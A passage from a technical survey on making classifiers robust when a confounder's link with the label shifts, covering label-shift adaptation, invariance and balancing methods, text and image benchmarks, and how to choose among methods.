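of cases, so the observed 28.4% implies that r is 10%. EM reaches the same answer gradually. Its estimate of r falls from 90% to 80% after one round, 50% after three and 11% after twenty.

The next table rescales the probabilities for a case in which A and B are both 1.

| Group | Source probability | New share ÷ old share | Adapted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1, Y = 1 | 95.5% | 1/9 | 26.8% |
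| C = 1, Y = 0 | 2.7% | 9 | 60.2% |
| C = 0, Y = 1 | 0.6% | 9 | 12.7% |
| C = 0, Y = 0 | 1.3% | 1/9 | 0.4% |

The probability that Y = 1, which is the sum of the first and third rows, falls from 96% to 39%. When A is 1 and B is 0, it rises from 39% to 96%. The classifier has therefore adapted, without any labels, to predict the opposite of B. This rule is wrong in 14% of cases, compared with 20% for following A.

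Adaptation reduces the error rate only if C and Y agree in more than 5/6 or fewer than 1/6 of cases. Between those values, the adapted labels are the same as A's, but the probabilities and the ranking of cases still improve unless C and Y agree in exactly 50% of cases.

### Results on images, text and X-rays

A network trained on data in which C and the label are strongly linked may learn to recognise little besides C, and rescaling can't recover what it didn't learn. Sun and colleagues therefore use logit adjustment, which trains the classifier to give the probabilities that would be right if all groups were equally common. Multiplying these by $p_s(c, y)$ recovers the probabilities for the source. Used without adaptation, the balanced classifier also serves as an approximately stable baseline.

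The first experiment used a version of Colored MNIST, a dataset of coloured digits, with 21 test distributions ranging from perfect positive to perfect negative correlation between colour and label. The training distribution was close to one extreme. With ordinary training, AUROC fell steadily as the test distribution moved away from the training one, while with logit adjustment or subsampling it stayed roughly constant. The adapted classifier's AUROC followed a U-shaped curve, equal to the balanced classifier's where colour and label were unrelated and higher everywhere else. The method estimated the group shares from batches of 64 or 512 unlabelled images, and with 512 its performance came close to that of a version given the true shares.

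The results were similar on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. The label was pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and the confounder was sex. Sex is easier to recognise in these images than the disease, with an AUROC of 0.97 against 0.86, so the network could easily use it as a shortcut. But the researchers created the shifts by resampling one collection, which guarantees that $P(X \mid C, Y)$ stays fixed.

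The benchmark datasets for worst-group accuracy have their own training and test mixes. The table gives average accuracy.

| Dataset | Largest group, training and test | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Subsampling | TTLSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 44%, 49% | 95.9% | 94.7% | 93.4% | 95.6% |
| Waterbirds | 73%, 39% | 93.2% | 93.1% | 93.5% | 95.2% |
| MultiNLI | 49%, 49% | 82.7% | 81.2% | 72.2% | 82.6% |
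| CivilComments | 55%, 65% | 88.0% | 84.5% | 79.6% | 85.0% |

Adaptation helped on Waterbirds, the only dataset with a large shift away from the main group. On CelebA and MultiNLI the distribution shifted little. On CivilComments the largest group became even more common, which favoured ordinary training.

Adapting for average accuracy can also lower accuracy on rare groups. When the balanced classifier was tuned for worst-group accuracy, adaptation lowered that accuracy on CelebA from 84.7% to 51.3%. The worst group is rare in the test data too, so the rescaling makes the classifier less likely to predict it. On Waterbirds, where the rare groups are more common in the test data than in training, adaptation raised worst-group accuracy from 88.4% to 93.7%.

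Incomplete records of C were less of a problem. Sun and colleagues hid C for 94% of the training examples and filled the gaps with predicted probabilities. Average accuracy fell by less than one point on three datasets and by about five points on CivilComments. The validation data still had complete records of C.

### When the estimate is wrong

EM takes the classifier's probabilities at face value, so calibration matters. Sun and colleagues use a method that divides the network's outputs by a constant T and adds a constant $b_m$ for each group m:

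$$p_s(m \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\frac{l_m(x)}{T} + b_m\right)$$

Here $l_m(x)$ is the raw output for group m. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that maximum likelihood with this kind of calibration did better than two popular methods that retrain the classifier with weights. On CheXpert, leaving out calibration lowered AUROC and made TTLSA much less accurate than the version given the true group shares, so most of the loss came from estimating the shares badly. In a simulation of ordinary label shift, *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) found that with perfect calibration, EM's estimate was almost as accurate as counting the true labels in the sample.

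Calibration does not help if $P(X \mid C, Y)$ changes. Suppose C still agrees with Y in 90% of cases at the new hospital, but A matches Y in only 60% because the scanner is different. A and B now agree in 57% of cases, so the method estimates that C and Y agree in 63%. It switches from B to A and is wrong 40% of the time, compared with 14% for the unadapted classifier. The estimated mix fits the unlabelled data perfectly, so only labelled cases would reveal the mistake. This is a realistic concern, since *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that real shifts often combine changes in the inputs with changes in the label shares. Sun and colleagues suggest that the assumption that $P(X \mid C, Y)$ stays fixed becomes more plausible as C covers more of the factors that vary, but then there are more groups and less data for each.

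Many other methods adapt a network to unlabelled data without stating what kind of shift they expect, and they can do harm when $P(C, Y)$ or $P(Y)$ changes. One approach adjusts the network to make its predictions more confident, but a network can be very confident about a bird because of its background. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) found that this approach performed worse on Waterbirds than no adaptation. Another approach recalculates the averages that a network uses to standardise its internal features. *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) tested it on ultrasound images for detecting fatty liver. When the test images all came from the class that made up 16% of the training data, accuracy dropped from 51.6% without adaptation to 21.9% with it. Newer methods that don't specify the expected shift may be safer. *Dual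 Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports average accuracy 4.54% higher than the next-best method on Colored MNIST and 1.37% higher on Waterbirds.

### Adapting without records of C

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proposes a method for training data that come from several environments but lack records of C. The method first finds a stable feature, such as A, using invariant risk minimisation or a similar technique. At the new site, it uses the stable feature to assign provisional labels, then relearns from those labels how to use the unstable feature, such as B.

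The provisional labels contain errors, so the method has to correct for them. Let $\hat{Y}$ be the provisional label, and let $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$ be the shares of cases with Y = 0 and Y = 1 that it gets right. Then

$$P(Y = 1 \mid B) = \frac{P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid B) + \epsilon_0 - 1}{\epsilon_0 + \epsilon_1 - 1}$$

The simplest provisional label is A itself, which makes both accuracies 0.8. At the new site, A is 1 in 28.4% of the cases with B = 1. The formula gives (0.284 + 0.8 − 1)/0.6 = 0.14, which is the true probability that Y = 1 when B = 1. To combine the two signals, one adds their log-odds and subtracts the log-odds of Y = 1 overall. For A = 1 and B = 1, this gives 39%, the same answer as before.

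The derivation assumes that $P(Y \mid A)$ is the same everywhere, that A is predictive of Y, and that A and B are independent given Y at the new site. A does not have to be very accurate, because the correction removes the effect of its errors. But if A is only slightly better than chance, the denominator is close to zero and the method needs a lot of unlabelled data.

In a simulation, the stable feature matched the label 75% of the time in every environment. The unstable feature matched it 95% and 70% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. There, the classifier trained the ordinary way was right 9.9% of the time, IRM 74.9% and the adapted classifier 89.2%, close to the maximum of 90%. The method also did well in a second simulation that violated the independence assumption. Gains on real images were smaller. Adaptation added about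 two to three points on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. On Camelyon17, a medical dataset, all the methods performed about equally well after proper tuning.

### Stability and average performance

Without any data from the new site, modellers have to choose between a stable model and an unstable one in advance. Subbaswamy and colleagues examine this trade-off in linear models with normally distributed variables, where a stable model has the same squared error in every environment. They compare it with the best model for each environment, which can also use the unstable relations. The two models perform equally well when the unstable relations vanish. If there is a single unstable relation, the best model's error approaches zero as that relation gets stronger, so the difference in error is largest when the relation is most informative.

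An unstable model trained in one environment also beats the stable one in similar environments, but its error grows quickly as environments become less similar. Subbaswamy and colleagues simulated this with one unstable relation, whose strength was 5 in training. They drew its strength in new environments from normal distributions centred on 5, with a range of standard deviations. The unstable model was better on average when the standard deviation was below 3.1, but its worst error was higher than the stable model's at every standard deviation they tried. They also tested a compromise that starts with the stable model and adds unstable inputs whenever this lowers the expected error. Its worst error was as high as the unstable model's until the standard deviation reached about 3.3.

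They then predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, using 17,379 records from two years and treating each season as an environment. The stable model used only humidity and wind speed, and the unstable one also used temperature and perceived temperature.

| Squared error | Unstable model | Stable model |
|---|---|---|
| Same season (median) | 37 | 41 |
| Other seasons (mean) | 51 | 58 |
| Other seasons (range from lowest to highest) | 105 | 35 |

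The unstable model was better on average even in new seasons, but its error varied three times as much. The comparison favored the stable model because the researchers chose its inputs using data from all four seasons.

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) found a similar advantage for unstable models. Models that used every input were more accurate than models that used only causes of the label, both in the original setting and in new ones. Adding effects of the label to the causes also improved accuracy in new settings. The natural shifts in those data were presumably too mild to reverse the useful associations, so these results are not evidence about the reversals that stable models protect against.

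### Choosing between adaptation and invariance

Adaptation requires data from the new setting, calibrated probabilities and a shift slow enough to estimate. An invariant classifier requires none of these once it is trained, but it is less accurate wherever the confounder C would have helped predict the label.

In the two-signal example, the agreement between C and Y can be hard to estimate. Suppose a clinic sees 64 patients a week and the agreement is 10%. One week of unlabelled cases gives an estimate with a 95% margin of error of about 20 percentage points, and eight weeks give a margin of about 7. But if the agreement has been falling by 5 points a week, the eight-week average is 17.5 points above the current value.

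A cautious clinic could use B only when the whole interval lies above 5/6 or below 1/6, and follow A otherwise. At 10% agreement, it would need about 600 patients before the whole interval fell below 1/6. Waiting does little harm, because adapting would reduce the error only from 20% to 14%, whereas reversing B when the true agreement is 90% would raise it to 86%.

Some users may not want to adapt the classifier even with good estimates. An adapted classifier uses traces of C by design, so if C is sex or race, two patients with the same signs of disease can get different predictions because their sex or race differs. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this is sometimes objectionable or forbidden, even if it improves accuracy.

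## Comparing methods and choosing one

Most of the results so far come from researchers who tested their own method on data they chose. A fair comparison gives every method the same data and the same amount of tuning. Tan and colleagues compared 18 methods for text classifiers this way on six tasks, using DeconDTN-Toolkit, their software for simulating shifts in $P(C, Y)$.

| Task | Label | Confounder | Examples used |
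|---|---|---|---|
| SHAC | Drug abuse | Which of two institutions the note came from | 2,162 |
| MIMIC-Location | Death in hospital | Emergency or other admission | 1,697 |
| HateSpeech | Hate speech | Synthetic text or forum posts | 6,996 |
| MIMIC-SubpopBench | Death in hospital | Sex | 3,681 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment | Whether the comment mentions Black people | 8,207 |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Fiction or another genre | 62,120 |

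C is the source of the text in the first three tasks and some other attribute in the other three. SHAC is the set of clinical notes that Ding and colleagues used in their stress tests.

For each task, Tan and colleagues selected examples so that the two labels were equally common, as were the two values of C. They trained with log₁₀ α = −0.6, so about 20% of cases with C = 1 and 80% of cases with C = 0 were positive. In the main test, log₁₀ α was +0.6, which reverses these percentages.

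Tan and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT with every method. For each method and task, they tried 16 random combinations of settings and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. They then repeated the training with five random seeds, which also changed the selection of examples. The table gives average results under the reversed association for the better-known methods.

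| Method | Worst-group accuracy, source tasks | Worst-group accuracy, attribute tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Upsampling | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Downsampling | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| LISA | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| DFR | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| IRM | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| MMD penalty | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Group DRO | 0.57 | 0.38 |

Upsampling balances the groups by repeating examples, and downsampling does so by discarding them. LISA trains on blends of two examples that share either a label or a value of C, but not both. DFR (deep feature reweighting) trains a network normally, then retrains only its last layer on a balanced subset.

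Balancing worked best, even though downsampling kept only about 40% of the training data, or roughly 400 examples on MIMIC-Location. DFR also balances part of its training. Tan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Teney and colleagues, which argues that LISA's gains may come from implicit balancing instead of blending. IRM beat ordinary training by 0.02 on the source tasks, which is no larger than the typical variation between seeds.

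Even the best methods were far from reliable. On MIMIC-Location, none had a worst-group accuracy above 0.47, and a coin toss would get 0.50.

To check whether stopping ordinary training at a different point would help, Tan and colleagues also saved each network ten times during training. No checkpoint's worst-group accuracy under the reversed association came close to its accuracy under the training association, so even someone with access to the reversed data could not have found a robust checkpoint. They tested only the settings already chosen for each task, so other settings might have done better.

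### Which groups the accuracy refers to

Resampling leaves a finished classifier's accuracy in each combination of C and Y unchanged, yet worst-group accuracy in this study falls almost in a straight line as log α rises. The likely explanation is in the appendices, which describe measures calculated separately for each value of C. A "group" therefore seems to be a whole source, with both labels in it. Its accuracy is

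$$\text{acc}(c) = \sum_y P(Y = y \mid C = c)\,\big(1 - e(c, y)\big)$$

The errors e(c, y) stay fixed, but the weights change with α.

Suppose a classifier is right in 90% of cases in the two combinations of C and Y that are common in training and in 50% of cases in the two that are rare. Its accuracy in each source is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% at log α = −0.6, and 58% at +0.6. Its accuracy in the worst combination is 50% at every α. Since a source's accuracy is an average over two combinations, worst-group accuracy in the usual sense cannot be higher than the published figures.

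Tan and colleagues report that α predicts worst-group accuracy well, with R² values of 0.86, 0.94 and 0.97 on the source tasks, and suggest monitoring α after deployment to estimate performance. Most of that fit is arithmetic, because with balanced variables the share of positives at C = 1 is α/(1 + α), and a straight line in log α fits this curve with an R² of 0.99 over the tested range. Monitoring α is still sound advice, but if P(X | C, Y) stays fixed, one can calculate the line from four group errors instead of fitting it.

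More importantly, the choice of groups affected the tuning, because the validation data had the same α as the training data. On the validation data, a stable classifier that is right 78% of the time in every combination of C and Y would score lower than the classifier above when the groups are sources (78% to 82%), but higher when the groups are those combinations (78% to 50%). The tuning could therefore still favor methods that relied on C, even though it used records of C.

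### Where the gains from balancing came from

The study also reports AUPRC in two ways. The pooled version ranks all test cases together, while the other ranks the cases within each value of C and averages the two results.

| Method | Source tasks, pooled | Source tasks, within C | Attribute tasks, pooled | Attribute tasks, within C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
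| Upsampling | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Downsampling | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Balancing improved the pooled ranking considerably but barely changed the ranking within each value of C. The model trained without balancing therefore ranked cases from the same source about as well as the balanced model did. The unbalanced model's main fault was giving one source systematically higher scores than the other.

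If C is known when the classifier is used, a separate cut-off for each source can correct much of this without retraining. The cut-offs can be chosen on held-out data from the training sites so that both sources have about the same error rate for each label.

### Why other methods gained so little

Balancing's success is convincing because the method is simple and worked well on all six tasks. The other methods' poor results are harder to interpret because the study did not use some of them as their theory requires.

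The groups for group DRO were the two sources, whereas Sagawa and colleagues used every combination of C and Y. A classifier that relies on C can do equally well in both sources during training. Group DRO then has no worse source to give more weight to, so we would expect it to match ordinary training, as it did.

IRM had a similar problem because its environments here were the two values of C. If the text reveals its source, a classifier can learn that positives are common in one source and rare in the other. The classifier's predictions are then optimal in both environments, so it satisfies the IRM constraint while relying fully on C. IRM needs environments that each contain both values of C and differ in how C relates to Y.

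The selected settings also kept the IRM penalty weak. On SHAC, the full penalty was due to start after 3,211 steps, but training lasted only 500. Training also ended before the full penalty started on three of the other five tasks. On the remaining two, the selected strength was λ = 1.9, far smaller than the values IRM needed in the earlier examples. A weak penalty is expected when settings are tuned on validation data in which C is still a useful shortcut.

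Most of the penalties compared, including MMD, push the features towards the same distribution in both sources regardless of the label, although Tan and colleagues' own theory requires independence given Y. But using the label was not enough by itself. CDANN, which trains a second network to guess the source from the features and the label and penalises features that make this easy, scored only 0.56 on the source tasks.

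The main comparison left out back-door adjustment. In a preliminary test with default settings, its worst-group accuracy was 0.52 on SHAC, against 0.83 for tuned ordinary training, and 0.39 on MIMIC-SubpopBench, against 0.28. The SHAC result seems to contradict Ding and colleagues, who found that the adjustment made performance more stable on the same notes. But they trained a logistic regression on fixed features, whereas this test fine-tuned a whole network, so the method may not carry over to fine-tuning.

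The study also tested only one direction of shift, used only binary C and Y, and kept $P(C)$ and $P(Y)$ fixed throughout. All the classifiers were versions of BERT, which is small by current standards, although Matton and colleagues' results suggest that balancing can work on larger language models too.

### Benchmarks with other kinds of shift

The best-known comparison of robust training methods uses images and mostly tests a different kind of shift. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, a benchmark of seven image datasets, each divided into several environments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods. In each run, they trained on all but one environment and tested on the one left out.

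No method improved on ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. When settings were chosen on validation data from the training environments, ordinary training scored 67.0%, IRM 66.0% and group DRO 65.5%. Ordinary training also beat the best previously published results on four of the datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect this was due to a larger network, careful tuning and strong data augmentation (training on randomly cropped, flipped or recoloured copies of the images).

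However, in six of the seven datasets, the images change between environments but the relation between an image and its label probably doesn't. In Rotated MNIST, for instance, the environments are digits rotated by different angles, and in PACS they are different styles of picture. A classifier for these datasets must handle unfamiliar images, which is different from ignoring a shortcut that was present in the training data.

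Colored MNIST is the only dataset in which a shortcut changes, and its average accuracy hides ordinary training's failure in the most important case, when the hidden environment is the one with reversed colours. There, ordinary training follows colour and should be right about 10% of the time. When either of the other environments is hidden, the training data include the reversed one, so colour is nearly useless in the pooled data. The network then has to rely on the digit, which can give 75% accuracy. The average of 10%, 75% and 75% is 53%, close to the 52.0% that ordinary training achieved.

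*Towards a Better Evaluation of Out-of-Domain Generalization* (2024) describes a benchmark that adds coloured lines to photographs and varies their link with the label over 101 environments, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Training uses five of these, at 0.50, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. Testing on so many environments shows how performance changes over the whole range, including where the association is reversed. Another benchmark in the paper applies 15 kinds of image corruption to the four environments of PACS, which gives 64 environments but no comparable shift in a shortcut.

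### Whether all inputs are better than causes alone

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt found that models using every input beat models using only the causes of the label on 16 tabular datasets (rows of recorded variables). This is the main evidence from tabular data that seems at first to count against invariance altogether.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) attributes this result to hidden confounders whose distribution changes between environments. In the paper's main setting, a hidden variable U influences both X and Y. $P(U)$ changes, but $P(X, Y \mid U)$ does not. Inputs that reveal something about U are then useful in every environment, even if they don't cause Y.

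If U plays the role of C, this is a mild form of shift in $P(C, Y)$. The confounder becomes more or less common, but its relation with the label stays the same. Suppose 80% of cases with C = 1 and 20% of cases with C = 0 are positive at every site. Predicting Y from C is then right 80% of the time, whether C = 1 in 50% or 90% of cases. If the two rates swap, as in the DeconDTN test, the same rule is right only 20% of the time.

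Reddy and colleagues also simulate a case in which the invariance methods fail. Y rises with X within every environment, but a regression on the pooled data gives the opposite trend because U differs between environments. IRM, V-REx and group DRO behaved similarly. Adding summaries of X for each environment, such as its mean and quantiles, recovered the right direction. Adding an input that was informative about U improved predictions further. The summaries require a batch of inputs from the new environment, so this approach is closer to adaptation than to invariance.

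The table shows which of these comparisons are relevant to a confounder whose link with the label may change.

| Comparison | What changes | Does the link between C and Y change? |
|---|---|---|
| DeconDTN-Toolkit | Share of positives for each value of C | Yes, it reverses |
| Colored MNIST | Link between colour and label | Yes, it reverses in one environment |
| Coloured lines on photographs | Link between lines and label | Yes, over the full range |
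| The other six DomainBed datasets | Mainly the appearance of the images | Probably not much |
| Corrupted PACS | Image quality and style | No |
| The 16 tabular datasets | Natural differences between environments | Unknown, but apparently not enough to make the extra inputs harmful |

### When accuracy on familiar data is misleading

On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on shifted data. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line". It doesn't always hold, but when it does, the method with the best validation score is also the best choice for shifted data.

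In the DeconDTN study, worst-group accuracy on the training mix was a poor predictor of worst-group accuracy under the reversed association. This evidence is limited because it comes from five runs of the same method on each task. Such runs usually have similar scores on the training mix, which makes any correlation hard to detect.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows more directly when the pattern breaks down. In its experiments, models were trained on versions of Colored MNIST with different amounts of label noise, then tested on data with no label noise and a weaker link between colour and label. Models that were more accurate on the training distribution were also more accurate on the test distribution when the training data had little noise, but less accurate on it when the training data had a lot.

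If 5% of labels are wrong, the digit can predict the label 95% of the time, and a colour that matches the label 85% of the time adds little. If 25% are wrong, the digit can predict the label only 75% of the time. A model can then gain accuracy by relying more on colour, but it loses accuracy when the link between colour and label weakens.

Memorisation also seems to contribute to this reversal. It also occurred on noisy satellite images, but disappeared when training stopped before the network fitted every example. A high validation score is therefore least trustworthy when labels are unreliable, a strong shortcut is available and the network fits its training data perfectly.

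### Choosing settings without target data

Every method has settings, such as the strength of a penalty or the number of training steps. The choice of settings can matter more than the choice of method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of choosing them. The table gives average accuracy on all seven datasets and on Colored MNIST alone.

| Data used to choose settings | ERM, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
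|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out cases from the training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment left out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Cases from the test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

On Colored MNIST, IRM reached 70.2% accuracy only with settings chosen on the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider that a valid benchmark, since a real user wouldn't have data from that environment. They argue that a method is incomplete unless it comes with a way to choose its settings.

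Each way of choosing a method assumes something about future data. Testing on held-out cases from the training environments is suitable if the new data will resemble those cases. Leaving out one environment at a time is suitable if the new environment comes from the same pool as the training environments and there are enough of them. Colored MNIST has only two training environments, so leaving one out leaves a single environment for training, and IRM needs at least two to compare.

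If the validation data include C, there is a better option that needs no target data. One measures each candidate's error in every combination of C and Y, then calculates its risk over the range of mixes that could plausibly occur. Let $\mathcal{Q}$ be that range. A cautious user would choose

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f\; \max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}}\; \sum_{c, y} q(c, y)\, \hat{e}_f(c, y)$$

Suppose C and Y are both balanced and there are three candidates. The first two columns of the table give each candidate's measured errors, and the other columns give the resulting overall error at different rates of agreement between C and Y.

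| Candidate | C and Y agree | C and Y disagree | 90% agreement (training) | 50% agreement | 10% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6% | 40% | 9.4% | 23.0% | 36.6% |
| Q | 12% | 20% | 12.8% | 16.0% | 19.2% |
| R | 18% | 18% | 18.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% |

Ordinary validation selects P. If agreement could fall as low as 10%, R has the lowest worst-case error. If it stays between 50% and 90%, Q is the better choice. The best candidate therefore depends on the range of agreement expected in future, which validation scores cannot determine.

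Small groups make these estimates noisy. SHAC has about 430 validation notes, and only about 43 belong to each of the two rare combinations. An accuracy of 70% on 43 notes has a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Someone who compares 16 settings this way could easily pick one that scored well by chance, so the final estimate should come from separate test data.

Without records of C, one can still leave out each environment in turn, but it is safer to compare the worst results than the averages. Suppose that, in the two-signal example, C and Y agree in 90%, 85% and 80% of cases in three environments. Signal B is then right 86%, 81.5% and 77% of the time, while signal A is right 80% of the time in each. B has the better average, 81.5%, but its worst result is below A's. Comparing worst results favours A here only because the link between C and Y is weak enough in one of the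 environments.

### Which method to try first

The right starting point depends mainly on which data are available.

| What is available | What to try first | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| C in the training data only | Balance the groups, and compare the result with group DRO on every combination of C and Y | Every group occurs in training, and $P(X \mid C, Y)$ is the same at the new site |
| C in the training data and at use | Train on balanced data with both X and C as inputs, or use a separate cut-off for each value of C | C affects the inputs in the same way at the new site |
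| No records of C, but several environments | Ordinary training as a baseline, then IRM or V-REx | The link between C and Y differs clearly between environments |
| C in the training data, and unlabelled cases from the new site | Estimate the new group shares and rescale the probabilities | Calibrated probabilities, and $P(X \mid C, Y)$ is the same at the new site |
| Labelled cases from the new site | Measure the error in each group there, then reweight or retrain | Enough labelled cases in the rare groups |

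The recommendation in the first row can change depending on the causal graph. In a causal-direction task where C and Y share a common cause, the better choice is a penalty that makes predictions independent of C, without balancing first.

Balancing is also difficult when C has many values. Tan and colleagues give the example of hundreds of rare conditions or medications, where the rarest category limits how much data downsampling can keep. Merging similar categories helps only if they affect the inputs in similar ways. Many of the methods don't extend naturally to a continuous C, such as age or exposure to pollution. One can divide C into bands, or include it as an input if it is also known when the classifier is used.

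For the third row, IRM can give wrong results in an anti-causal task when base rates differ between the environments, and V-REx can do so when label noise differs. If neither method does better on the held-out environments than ordinary training, there is little reason to accept the extra complexity.

A hospital may fit several rows at once. It could begin with a balanced classifier, collect unlabelled cases after deployment and adapt the classifier once the estimated shares are precise enough. It could then use a few hundred labelled cases to check whether the errors within each group have changed.

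A hospital with one environment, no records of C and no data from the new site fits none of the rows. Nothing in its data separates a stable signal from a shortcut, so better training can't solve the problem. Tan and colleagues recommend drawing the causal graph before collecting data, while it is still possible to record likely confounders or sample in a way that avoids the association. If the data already exist, recording C for a few hundred validation cases is probably the most useful next step, because the hospital can then measure how much its classifier depends on C.
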